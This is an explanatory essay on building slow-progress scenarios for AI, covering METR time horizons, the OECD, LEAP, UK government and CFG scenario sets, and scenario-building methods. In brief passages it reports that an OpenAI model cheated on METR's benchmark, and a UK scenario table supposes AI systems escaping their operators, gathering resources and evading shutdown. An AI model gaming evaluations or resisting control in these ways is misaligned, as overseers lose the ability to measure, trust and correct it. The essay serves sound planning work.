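# Slow-progress scenarios for advanced AI: how to build them and why they get less attention

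## What a slow-progress scenario is

A slow-progress scenario describes a future in which the most capable AI systems improve much more slowly than they did in the years just before it was written. In the extreme case, a stall, they stay near their level at the start of the scenario. Governments, companies and researchers use such scenarios alongside fast ones, in which progress keeps its recent pace or accelerates, to test whether a plan would work in both. The best-known fast scenario is *AI 2027*, published by a group of forecasters in 2025, in which AI systems take over AI research. "Slow progress" refers only to the most capable systems of the day, known as the frontier, because cheaper and smaller systems could keep catching up for years after the frontier stopped advancing.

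### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a coherent story of how some future could come about, whereas a forecast is a probability or a date that events can prove wrong. For example, in January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at the AI testing organisation METR, forecast how long a software task AI could complete about half the time by the end of the year, measured in the hours a human engineer would need. Her median was 24 hours, with about a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought these numbers much too conservative. A new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, with ten months of the year left.

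Nobody can mark a scenario right or wrong in this way. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which the UK's Government Office for Science wrote for policymakers, describes five futures and assigns no likelihood to any of them. It cites deep uncertainty, meaning that planners do not know the range of possible outcomes or their odds, and that more data would not settle the matter. A department that waits for experts to agree on a number may miss its deadline for deciding, and one that plans only for the most likely future is unprepared for the others. With a set of scenarios, a department can consider how a policy, such as a retraining scheme for office workers, would fare if AI slowed down or sped up. GO-Science left UK government action out of all five scenarios so that officials could add their own policies.

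A reader who finds a scenario convincing still does not know how much weight to give it, and may easily mistake a vivid story with dates in it for a prediction. Some authors use both scenarios and forecasts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute for the second *International AI Safety Report*, which they wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. They judged it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically.

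### Four meanings of "slow"

Two people who both expect "slow AI" may expect very different worlds, because the word covers at least four things.

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone does. Adoption is how widely people use AI systems and how much freedom to act they give them. GO-Science treats the two as separate uncertainties, and two of its scenarios show why. In both, AI progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms humans at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Slow Burn", adoption is also limited, and AI causes less disruption than people expected. In "Open Frontier", adoption is significant, with a large role for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many workers lose their jobs, and security measures struggle to contain the harm. A labour ministry that planned only for "Slow Burn" would be badly unprepared for "Open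 Frontier".

Adoption can also lag behind frontier capabilities. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, even though the frontier is the same for all of them.

A slow-progress scenario is also different from a late date for human-level AI ("long timelines"). The date depends on how fast AI improves, how far it still has to go, and what counts as human level. Someone could expect AI to keep improving at programming as fast as it did in 2026 and still not expect human-level AI until the 2040s, because she thinks it requires a kind of judgment that those gains don't bring. Or AI might already be so close to human level that it could get there before 2030 even if progress slowed by half.

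Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and in a slow takeoff this happens gradually rather than overnight. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 that a takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades. That would be an economic upheaval by any ordinary standard, so a scenario describing a slow takeoff would be a fast-progress scenario.

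In a slow-progress scenario, AI capabilities improve slowly. The writer still has to decide how quickly people adopt AI, and should state that assumption, because much of what readers will care about (jobs, security, public services) depends on it.

### What AI progress is made of

Frontier systems improve because developers put more into them, so a scenario writer who wants a slowdown has to say which input runs short. One input is compute, the computing power for training, testing and running AI systems. Another is data, the material that systems learn from, including text, images and practice problems with answers a computer can check. A third is algorithmic progress, which means better methods that achieve the same ability with less compute. Researchers find these methods, and they need compute to test their ideas.

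Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives a simple model of AI progress that leaves out data. Overall capability follows "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Because the two multiply, their growth rates add. If each supplied half of the growth and training compute stopped growing, progress would fall to half its former speed. It would probably fall further, because the experiments used to develop new algorithms also run on chips.

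The same calculation works for a speed-up. For overall progress to double while training compute grows as before, algorithmic progress has to run at about two and a half to three times its old pace. Cotra then assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter about equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Allowing for some doubt about the size of the speed-up, she squares a range of two to three, which means researchers would have to get four to nine times as much done. On the same assumption, if a developer lost half its research labour, its algorithmic progress would slow by only about 29%.

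In the model, each improvement also takes more work to find than the last, so inputs have to keep growing to hold progress steady. Progress therefore slows if the growth of money, chips or research effort levels off, even if none of them shrinks.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known yardstick for frontier capability is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. They work at METR, short for Model Evaluation & Threat Research. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which ran from one-second choices (which of these files is a script?) to projects that take a person 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, for a total of 2,529 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task, and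 the researchers estimated a length for the 21 tasks that nobody had timed. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. Last, the team fitted a curve to each system's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. For each system, the fitting procedure finds β, which sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and the time horizon h. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, so the probability of success is 50%.

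A 50% horizon of two hours means that the system should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Whether it succeeds depends partly on the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where predicted success reaches 80%, and Kwa and colleagues found it four to six times shorter. Even 80% is a poor success rate for work that nobody checks, and a system with a 50% horizon of ten hours would reach it only on tasks of about two hours or less.

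The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system can run alone, since AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because many workers could split them up.

The original tasks, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the measure leaves out much of ordinary work. The human times also come from people new to the material. When METR timed people on fixes to its own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, and the contractors' times roughly predicted how well the AI systems performed. An eight-hour horizon is therefore closer to a day's work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee.

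Benchmark results can differ greatly from performance on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates he derived from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the AI research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own work tasks and none met the standard it sets for employees.

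For a slow scenario, though, the rate of improvement matters more than the level of performance. Kwa and colleagues found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. Naam thinks the gap between messier and cleaner tasks is widening, based on OpenAI's figures from June to October 2026. Those figures cover only a few months, and he compares them with extrapolated horizons rather than measured ones, so it is still unclear whether the gap is widening.

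The individual horizon estimates are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By mid-2026, the test was also nearly too easy for the models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in the enlarged suite took people 16 hours or more, and METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and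 more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

The frontier time horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours by February 2026. METR's latest measurement, published on 20 November 2026, uses a new suite with much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). AI has also begun to speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that capabilities at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, were progressing about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D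 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times and says AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the gain. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Progress looks weaker on tasks where success is hard to check. In one task in METR's new suite, models design AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Models are still improving on this task, though. A year earlier METR rated every model "clearly below the bar", and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal.

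These rates set a high baseline for a slow scenario written now. A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. Kwa and colleagues measured a doubling about every seven months for 2019 to 2025, which multiplies it by a little over three. A return to that older rate would be a marked slowdown, but by November 2027 AI systems would still be able to finish software tasks that take people more than three working weeks.

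## Fixing the starting point and defining "slow"

A scenario writer needs a baseline before working out why AI might slow down. The baseline consists of a starting date, what the best systems could do on that date, and how fast they improve from there. Three recent sets of scenarios show the problems that arise without a clear one. The OECD published a scenario in which progress stalls at a level AI had already passed. A survey of experts included a "slow" scenario that some readers found far too fast and others thought had already happened. The lowest score on the UK government's capability scale still means AI much better than today's.

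### What to record

A useful record includes the model, the test, its version and the success rate, because changing the test changes the numbers. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older ones by less. A writer who takes the starting figure from one version of the test and later figures from another may report a speed-up or slowdown that comes entirely from the change in the test.

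The test also needs tasks longer than the best current models can handle. From May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it didn't release its suite of longer tasks until November. Scenarios written that summer therefore had no reliable starting horizon for the strongest models. Some of those models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no published figure.

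Even a good estimate of the horizon is less certain than the estimate of how fast it is growing. ErnestScribbler thought horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, but at a doubling every 3.6 months, that is only about four months of progress, which matters little in a scenario that runs to 2030. Counting in doublings also suits the current range of task lengths, because Fithian found that difficulty for AI rises steadily with each doubling of human time once tasks take more than about half an hour.

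"Slower than recently" still depends on how far back "recently" goes. On METR's January figures, the time horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. A future doubling time of 131 days would therefore be fast compared with the trend since 2019 but slow compared with the trend since 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which had not happened by November 2026. For a scenario that starts now, a reasonable threshold for "slow" is a doubling time of seven months or more, which is about half the recent rate and close to the long-run average.

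One measure is not enough, because progress may slow on some kinds of work and not on others. A record for December 2026 would put METR's time horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra beside weaker results on judgment, such as Newsroom America's report that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It should also include the much shorter horizons that Naam took from OpenAI's and Google's internal work.

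### The OECD's stall

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, released its scenarios in February 2026. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, described four futures for mid-2030, using information available up to October 2025. They gave no probabilities. The nine experts they interviewed mostly expected something like the two middle scenarios, though some found a stall plausible. To make the futures concrete, the team attached a rule for the time horizon to each one and applied it to seven kinds of task. For software, at 50% success, the rules give these results:

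| Scenario | Rule for the time horizon | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Levels off at double its 2025 length | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress Continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
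| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

Passenger aircraft became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound. Antibiotic discovery was rapid from the 1940s to the 1960s and slowed once researchers had found the easier drugs. These cases show that a technology can improve quickly for decades and then slow down or stop, but not how close AI was to that point in 2025. An observer in 1945 could have predicted that aircraft speeds were about to level off and missed fifteen more years of rapid gains. The aircraft case also mixes capability with adoption, since engineers did build faster planes but airlines found them impractical for ordinary travel.

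The calculation, given in an annex, starts from a horizon of 137 minutes, METR's original figure for GPT-5, and a doubling time of seven months. Doubling 137 minutes gives 274, or just over four and a half hours, which the paper rounds down to "4 hours". So the stall allows for one more doubling, which Hobbs and colleagues expected to take about six months if the trend held.

In "Progress Slows", each doubling of the horizon takes 30% longer than the one before. The first takes 7 months, the second 9.1, the third 11.8 and the fourth 15.4, for a total of about 43 months. The fifth would take 20 months, nearly three times as long as the first. Mid-2030 falls a little over halfway through the fifth doubling, when the horizon is about 57 hours.

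The paper gives these 57 hours as "2 days" because it counts 24 hours to the day. Its month is likewise 43,830 minutes, every minute of an average calendar month. But 57 hours of human work is about seven ordinary working days, so a reader who takes "2 days" to mean 16 hours of work will underestimate the amount by a factor of more than three. The 24 days in "Progress Continues" come to more than three months of full-time work, although the scenario's summary describes tasks that take a person roughly a month.

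The starting points are also inconsistent. The annex gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes in its text but 137 in its table. The paper rates AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language and problem solving, and in the stall these ratings stay fixed until 2030. The ratings describe AI in late 2024, so this part of the stall begins almost a year before the rest.

The larger problem was how quickly AI improved. On 19 December 2025, two months before the OECD paper appeared, METR estimated a horizon of 289 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, already above the 274 minutes that the stall scenario projected for 2030. That estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 110 to 1,268 minutes, but by February the frontier had reached about 12 hours. The change of test explains some of the rise. If the stall had started from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the newer suite, it would have levelled off at about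 seven hours, and AI would still have passed it.

Anyone who tested a plan against the OECD's stall in 2026 was testing it against systems weaker than those already on sale. The "Progress Slows" figure of 57 hours is nearly as outdated. Faisal puts the frontier in November 2026 at about 40 hours, a working week, and at the present rate it would pass 57 hours early in 2027, more than three years ahead of the scenario.

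Hobbs and colleagues stated their cut-off openly and called their projections illustrative, and four months is a short time to publish an intergovernmental paper. Their timing was also unlucky. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), Anthropic's models began to improve almost twice as fast on the company's benchmark index from the month of the cut-off. Even without that acceleration, the seven-month doubling time was cautious. METR's January figures put the doubling time since 2023 at just over four months, so "progress continues" under the OECD's rule would have meant a slowdown from the recent pace.

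The rules still work because they can be applied to any starting point. With a 40-hour horizon and a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026, the stall levels off at 80 hours, or two working weeks. "Progress Slows" reaches roughly 2,200 hours by mid-2030, which is more than a working year and nearly 40 times the original figure. Most of that gap comes from the higher starting level. The comparison is rough because the two starting figures come from different sets of tasks, but no plausible correction would close the gap. A year-old slow scenario may therefore describe a very different world from a new one built on the same rule.

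### LEAP's slow scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of experts called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). For one question in the first survey, in 2025, experts read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030 and predicted what share of the panel would then say that each one best matched reality. The average prediction was 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, though a predicted share of votes is not the same as a probability.

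In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can write a literature review on almost any topic as well as a good PhD student, but it rarely solves a hard problem in a new way. Scientific breakthroughs still come almost entirely from laboratories run by people. AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person around eight hours. It resolves most customer complaints and can book a week's family holiday. It writes respectable short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting. Listeners rate its three-minute songs as highly as a major label's. No car can drive itself everywhere. In some homes, robots make coffee and load the dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help.

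The instructions are about capability, not adoption. An ability counts only if an AI system that has it costs no more to run than a professional's salary for the same amount of time. The system should also generally be about as reliable as the people who do the work.

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow (2025) objected that this is far too much progress for the lowest of three options. She read the scenario as describing human-level AI or something close. She pointed out that the forecasting site Metaculus did not expect the household robots until mid-2032. She would have preferred a lowest option in which AI stagnates or makes modest, incremental gains. She worried that respondents take the range of options as a guide to what is reasonable, and so give too little thought to anything slower.

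One of the LEAP report's authors replied that respondents pick the best-matching scenario, so an expert who expects a stall can still choose "slow". More scenarios would have made the survey longer, and people answer long surveys less carefully. The question was not meant to cover the extremes, which other questions in the survey handle better. The author added that some people had made the opposite complaint, that the slow scenario had already been achieved.

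Both complaints are possible because "slow" describes how much AI improves between 2025 and 2030, and the survey specified only its abilities in 2030. Readers had to judge the 2025 level themselves. Someone who already found AI a competent assistant in 2025 would see almost no progress in the scenario, while someone who found AI unreliable would see an enormous leap.

Readers can also interpret the wording differently. Under the instructions, AI has an ability only if it succeeds as often as a professional, but some readers credit it with abilities it shows only now and then. A list of examples can be read as everything AI can do or as a sample from thousands of similar abilities. The scenario is also uneven, so a reader who gives most weight to the literature reviews may think it has arrived, while one who gives most weight to the robots will think it is years away.

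The line about software jobs is the easiest to compare with a measurement. When the dispute began in November 2025, METR's highest published horizons were around two to three hours, so eight-hour jobs were out of reach for most purposes. Three months later the horizon was 12 hours, but only at 50% success, a rate no client would accept from a freelancer. Horizons at 80% success have been four to six times shorter, which would put the November 2026 frontier at about seven to ten hours. AI may therefore have reached this part of the slow scenario four years early on tidy, self-contained tasks. Real freelance jobs are messier, and the much shorter horizons inside OpenAI and Google suggest that AI has not yet reached that level on them.

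Yarrow overstated how advanced the scenario is, since AI in it still can't write a novel or work in an unfamiliar kitchen, but she was right that it has no lower bound. The best-match rule may be adequate for counting votes, but under it "slow" covers everything from no progress at all to robots loading dishwashers. A planner who hears that experts gave it 28% can't tell which they had in mind.

Nobody knows how much the framing changed the answers. One defender of the question argued that respondents would have given the slow scenario more weight if they had found it too ambitious to be a floor. Yarrow replied that a single version of a question can't reveal a framing effect. Framing can have a large effect. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI that outperforms people was 2047 when the question referred to "tasks" and 2116 when it referred to "occupations".

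Another participant in the discussion suggested that the lowest option say AI had not improved significantly since 2025, though people might use it much more, and that a separate question ask what AI could already do. LEAP's designers had tried a version with a section on current abilities but dropped the section to keep the survey short. A scenario writer has room for a paragraph on the starting point.

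### The UK's capability scale

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* avoids some of these problems. It gives a dated starting point, including METR's 12-hour time horizon for February 2026, and treats capability and adoption separately. It scores each main uncertainty from 1 to 5, and both of its slow scenarios, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", score 1 for capability.

The report labels this score "minimum" in a table, but notes that it is not an absolute minimum and that AI at this level would be substantially more capable than in 2026. In both scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. In "Slow Burn", the causes are limited compute, the design of current systems and a shortage of good data for specialised work. In "Open Frontier", a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. By 2030, AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. It still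 needs occasional human intervention, and it struggles with open-ended work and retaining what it learns on the job.

Therefore, none of the five scenarios describes a stall, or even a slowdown that begins in 2027. The years before the slowdown could matter more than the slowdown itself. If the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2028, it would grow more than a hundredfold, from a working week to over two working years. If it doubled at the older pace of every seven months, it would reach about three months. Progress could slow after 2028 in either case, and GO-Science gives no time horizon for 2030 that would show which one it means.

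There are good reasons to set the floor high. GO-Science wanted scenarios that would challenge officials' assumptions, and officials already know a world with today's AI. Some further improvement is very likely. Companies can get more out of existing models by building them into better products, and even Hobbs and colleagues, who included a stall, conceded that at least some advances in algorithms are likely before 2030. The OECD's experience also shows how quickly a low floor can become obsolete, and GO-Science made this much less likely by assuming that progress continues until 2028.

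Without a scenario in which AI stalls, the set can hide weaknesses in plans that rely on AI getting better. Suppose a tax authority intends to close its call centres in 2029 because AI agents will by then be as good as a competent human assistant at well-defined tasks. AI reaches that level even in the two slow scenarios, so it would be capable enough for the plan in all five. If AI stayed as unreliable as it was in 2026, the plan would fail, but none of the scenarios covers that possibility. Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out a stall by 2030.

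Since then the evidence has moved against a stall. METR's November measurements show no sign of one beginning, and a planner could reasonably give it a low probability. It is still worth including because it is the easiest scenario to write, since the writer has to imagine only what happens as more people use existing AI, not any new abilities. A great deal can still change during a stall in capability, and the OECD's version allows for this by having adoption continue throughout.

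### A checklist for the starting point

1. Give one starting date and use it for every figure. If the evidence stops earlier than the publication date, say when.
2. Name the measure, the version of the test, the success rate and the model. Give long tasks in working hours, so that nobody has to guess how long a "day" is.
3. Define "slow" as a rate, and say which past period it is slower than. In December 2026, a doubling time of seven months or more would qualify.
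4. Include a true floor, in which the best systems in the final year are no better than those on the starting date, or at most one doubling ahead.
5. Describe what AI can do separately from how widely people use it, and vary the two independently.
6. Decide in advance when to rewrite. One trigger is a new measurement that passes the scenario's figure for its final year. Another is the calendar, and six months is a sensible limit while the horizon more than triples in that time.

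## Choosing a method

Someone writing a fast scenario can extend a trend line and describe the results. A slow scenario breaks with the trend, so its writer has to decide what changes, when, and what else changes with it. Forecasting models handle such breaks poorly, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that stories and simulations may be especially useful for thinking about them.

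*The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) catalogues 23 techniques for building scenarios. Four matter most for slow AI scenarios: a workshop built around two axes, a grid of combinations (morphological analysis), a single dated story, and working backwards from an end state. The choice of method affects how many slow futures end up in a set and whether anyone notices the ones that are missing.

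### Two axes

The workshop method goes back to Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a US defence think tank. In the late 1940s, according to strategy+business, he began telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. He later founded the Hudson Institute, and in 1967 the oil company Shell used its expertise in a first set of long-term studies. *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, published by Polytechnique Insights, reports that one aim was to test the idea of "eternal growth".

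Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell's French company, tried Kahn's approach on his own market. Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that his team picked two uncertainties: whether natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, would be plentiful, and whether France would open up an oil market that favoured national companies. Each had two possible outcomes, which gave four scenarios.

Scenario workshops still use a two-by-two grid. Participants list the forces that could shape the future and choose the two that are most important and most uncertain as the grid's axes. They name the four boxes, write a story for each, and discuss what each would mean for the decision at hand. Bishop and colleagues say this has been the default technique since Peter Schwartz's *The Art of the Long View* popularised it in 1991.

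Wack was disappointed with his first grid. He found that combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. He made more progress by studying each oil-producing country in turn. No country had both ample reserves and a use for all the money they could bring in, so producers would eventually hold back output and prices would rise. He called facts like this "predetermined elements" and thought planners should separate them from the real uncertainties before writing anything. In a slow AI scenario, data centres already under construction are nearly predetermined. Most will probably open even if investors lose interest tomorrow, so a funding slump would take a year or more to affect the supply of compute.

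Shell's planners also had trouble keeping a slow scenario. In 1972 their set included one in which ten years of weak economic growth kept oil demand down and prevented a shortage. By 1973 the world economy was booming, and they dropped it as implausible. A severe recession soon followed, but it came with an oil crisis, so the scenario would still have been wrong. Even so, the planners had ruled out a long slump partly because the economy was strong, and anyone judging a slow AI scenario in December 2026 may be tempted to dismiss it because of current conditions.

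A two-axis grid suits a team that has a day and a clear question. If one axis is the speed of AI progress and the other is adoption, two of the four boxes describe slow progress. But the grid leaves out the cause of the slowdown, which matters because progress can resume after a funding slump when investors return, while more money may do little to overcome a technical limit. A team that wants to prepare for slow progress could therefore assume slow progress in all four boxes and use the axes for its cause and for adoption.

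Four boxes also avoid a problem with sets of three. Bishop and colleagues note that planners stopped using best-case, worst-case and middle-case scenarios because clients almost always chose the middle one. LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios carry the same risk, and its experts expected the moderate one to be the most popular choice.

### Morphological analysis

Morphological analysis extends the grid to any number of uncertainties. The analyst gives each uncertainty a column and lists its possible states underneath. One state from each column makes the outline of a scenario. The number of outlines grows quickly, and five uncertainties with three states each give 243. To reduce the number, the analyst compares states two at a time and rules out every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

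A small example shows how this works for AI. Suppose the growth of compute can stay on trend, halve or stop. Returns to investors can be high or low, and adoption can be broad or narrow. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The analyst might strike out on-trend compute with low returns, because investors would stop paying for chips, which removes two. She might also strike out high returns with narrow adoption, because developers need customers, which removes three. Seven remain:

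| Compute growth | Returns | Adoption | A world that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trend | High | Broad | The boom continues |
| Halved | High | Broad | Power and chips are scarce, but customers keep paying |
| Halved | Low | Broad | Everyone uses AI, but price competition eats the profits |
| Halved | Low | Narrow | Customers lose interest and investors cut back |
| None | High | Broad | War cuts off new chips, and the owners of existing ones do well |
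| None | Low | Broad | After a crash, cheap AI from the boom years is everywhere |
| None | Low | Narrow | Both money and users desert AI |

In six of the seven rows, compute grows more slowly than before. Someone who writes a single "slow" scenario has picked one of these six, perhaps without realising it. The differences matter to decision-makers. For example, a government might face complaints that AI companies charge too much in the fifth row, while in the last row it might have to decide whether to rescue those companies.

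The six also differ in how slow they are. In Cotra's simple model, if growth in training compute supplies half of progress, halving that growth slows progress by a quarter. The time horizon would then double about every 4.8 months instead of every 3.6, still well under the seven-month threshold for "slow". If compute stopped growing, the doubling time would be about 7.2 months, just over the threshold. Both estimates are probably too low, because experiments need compute too.

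The analyst should then reconsider the struck-out pairs, because both exclusions are open to doubt. Compute can stay on trend for a few years despite low returns, since companies commit to data centres long before they know what they will earn. Governments might also pay for compute for strategic reasons. This pair is much less plausible in 2030 than in 2027, so it may be better to strike it out only for the later years.

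High returns with narrow adoption may already be close to reality. GO-Science reports that only about one in four firms uses AI, and that fewer than a third of employees in those firms use it. Over roughly the same period, revenues at OpenAI and Anthropic grew several-fold a year. This suggests that a small group of heavy users can support a very large industry, though revenue is not profit, so investors may not do well. Restoring both pairs brings back all 12 combinations, eight of which are slow.

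The example also leaves out technical limits, in which developers keep adding compute but get smaller and smaller gains. Adding a fourth column for whether extra compute still brings the usual gains doubles the grid to 24 combinations. The original two strikes leave 14, and 13 of those are slow. A missing column is harder to spot than a bad strike because nothing in the grid points to it. Bishop and colleagues similarly object that methods built on known uncertainties can miss developments nobody yet considers uncertain. Even so, the grid is the best of the four methods for a writer who suspects that "slow" covers several different worlds and wants to see them side by side.

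### The UK government's two exercises

GO-Science used this method in 2023 for a set of scenarios it prepared quickly for that November's AI Safety Summit. According to GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), workshops and desk research produced 27 smaller uncertainties, which the team grouped into five: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; level and distribution of use; and geopolitics. The team gave each of the five two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They tested every outcome against every other to cut these to 13, and experts then voted to help choose the final five. More than 70 experts contributed to the project.

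GO-Science admitted that limiting each uncertainty to two values was unrealistic, and it restored intermediate values at the end by scoring each scenario from 1 to 5. The vote is a less obvious weakness. It was meant to pick diverse and interesting scenarios, and a future in which little happens could easily be rejected as uninteresting.

One slow scenario, "AI Disappoints", survived. In it, AI improves more slowly than many people expected, and investors start looking for the next big thing. It scored 1 for capability, 4 for safety and 2 for use. By 2026 its starting point was out of date, because the low end of the 2023 capability scale described systems that could only respond to prompts under human oversight, and AI agents had already gone well beyond that.

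For the June 2026 update, GO-Science rewrote the evidence and every scenario. It made labour displacement a separate uncertainty, because how widely people use AI and what it does to jobs are different questions. It also moved constraints such as compute under capability. The uncertainties, now six, are each scored on a five-point scale, which allows 15,625 combinations, and the team updated its existing framework rather than starting again from a full grid. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn", and its adoption score fell from 2 to 1. "AI Wild West", in which progress had been moderate, became "Open Frontier", and its capability score fell from 3 to 1. As a result, two of the five scenarios are now slow, up from one.

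The two share a slowdown after 2028 and almost the same AI in 2030, but nearly everything else is different:

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the slowdown | Limited compute, limits of current designs, too little good specialist data | Geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips |
| Markets | A crash in 2028 ruins many start-ups, with most of the losses recovered by 2030 | Businesses switch to cheaper open-weight models, and leading developers lose value |
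| Adoption | At about the pace of electrification, with tight limits on what AI may do | At about the pace of the internet, often with wide access and autonomy |
| Jobs | Losses mainly in junior, routine roles | Considerable layoffs in exposed sectors, including some middle managers |
| Cyberattacks | Defenders generally keep up | Attackers are generally ahead, and AI can run campaigns lasting weeks |
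| Loss of control | Agents delete emails or fall to hijackers, with limited damage | Some systems escape their operators, gather resources and evade shutdown |

Slow progress does not make AI safe in these scenarios. "Slow Burn" scores 4 for security and "Open Frontier" scores 2, although AI is equally capable in both. The extra harm in "Open Frontier" comes from who can obtain and modify the models and how much people let AI do unsupervised.

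Because capability now includes constraints, a chip shortage caused by war and a shortage of good data both get a score of 1. Readers need the stories to learn why progress slowed, and therefore what might restart it.

Even when a set includes slow scenarios, its users may leave them out. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the 2026 set, it assumed high AI capability and kept only the three faster scenarios. This focus was reasonable because the department wanted to know how the health system should deploy and govern advanced AI. But as a result, the department did not consider a health service whose AI still needs regular human help.

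### CFG's "Plateau"

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built a larger grid and turned the results into dated stories. CFG says it started with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold and whether anyone can download very powerful models. This gave 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, grouped the rest, and ended up with five scenarios with two endings each.

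Two of CFG's choices weakened the grid's coverage of slow progress. One was to set aside factors it considered "upstream", meaning that they caused the nine it kept. These included a shortage of training data, a global recession, limits on chip production, a Chinese move on Taiwan and a public backlash, which are most of the reasons AI might slow down. They could still appear in the stories, but the grid no longer distinguished one kind of slowdown from another.

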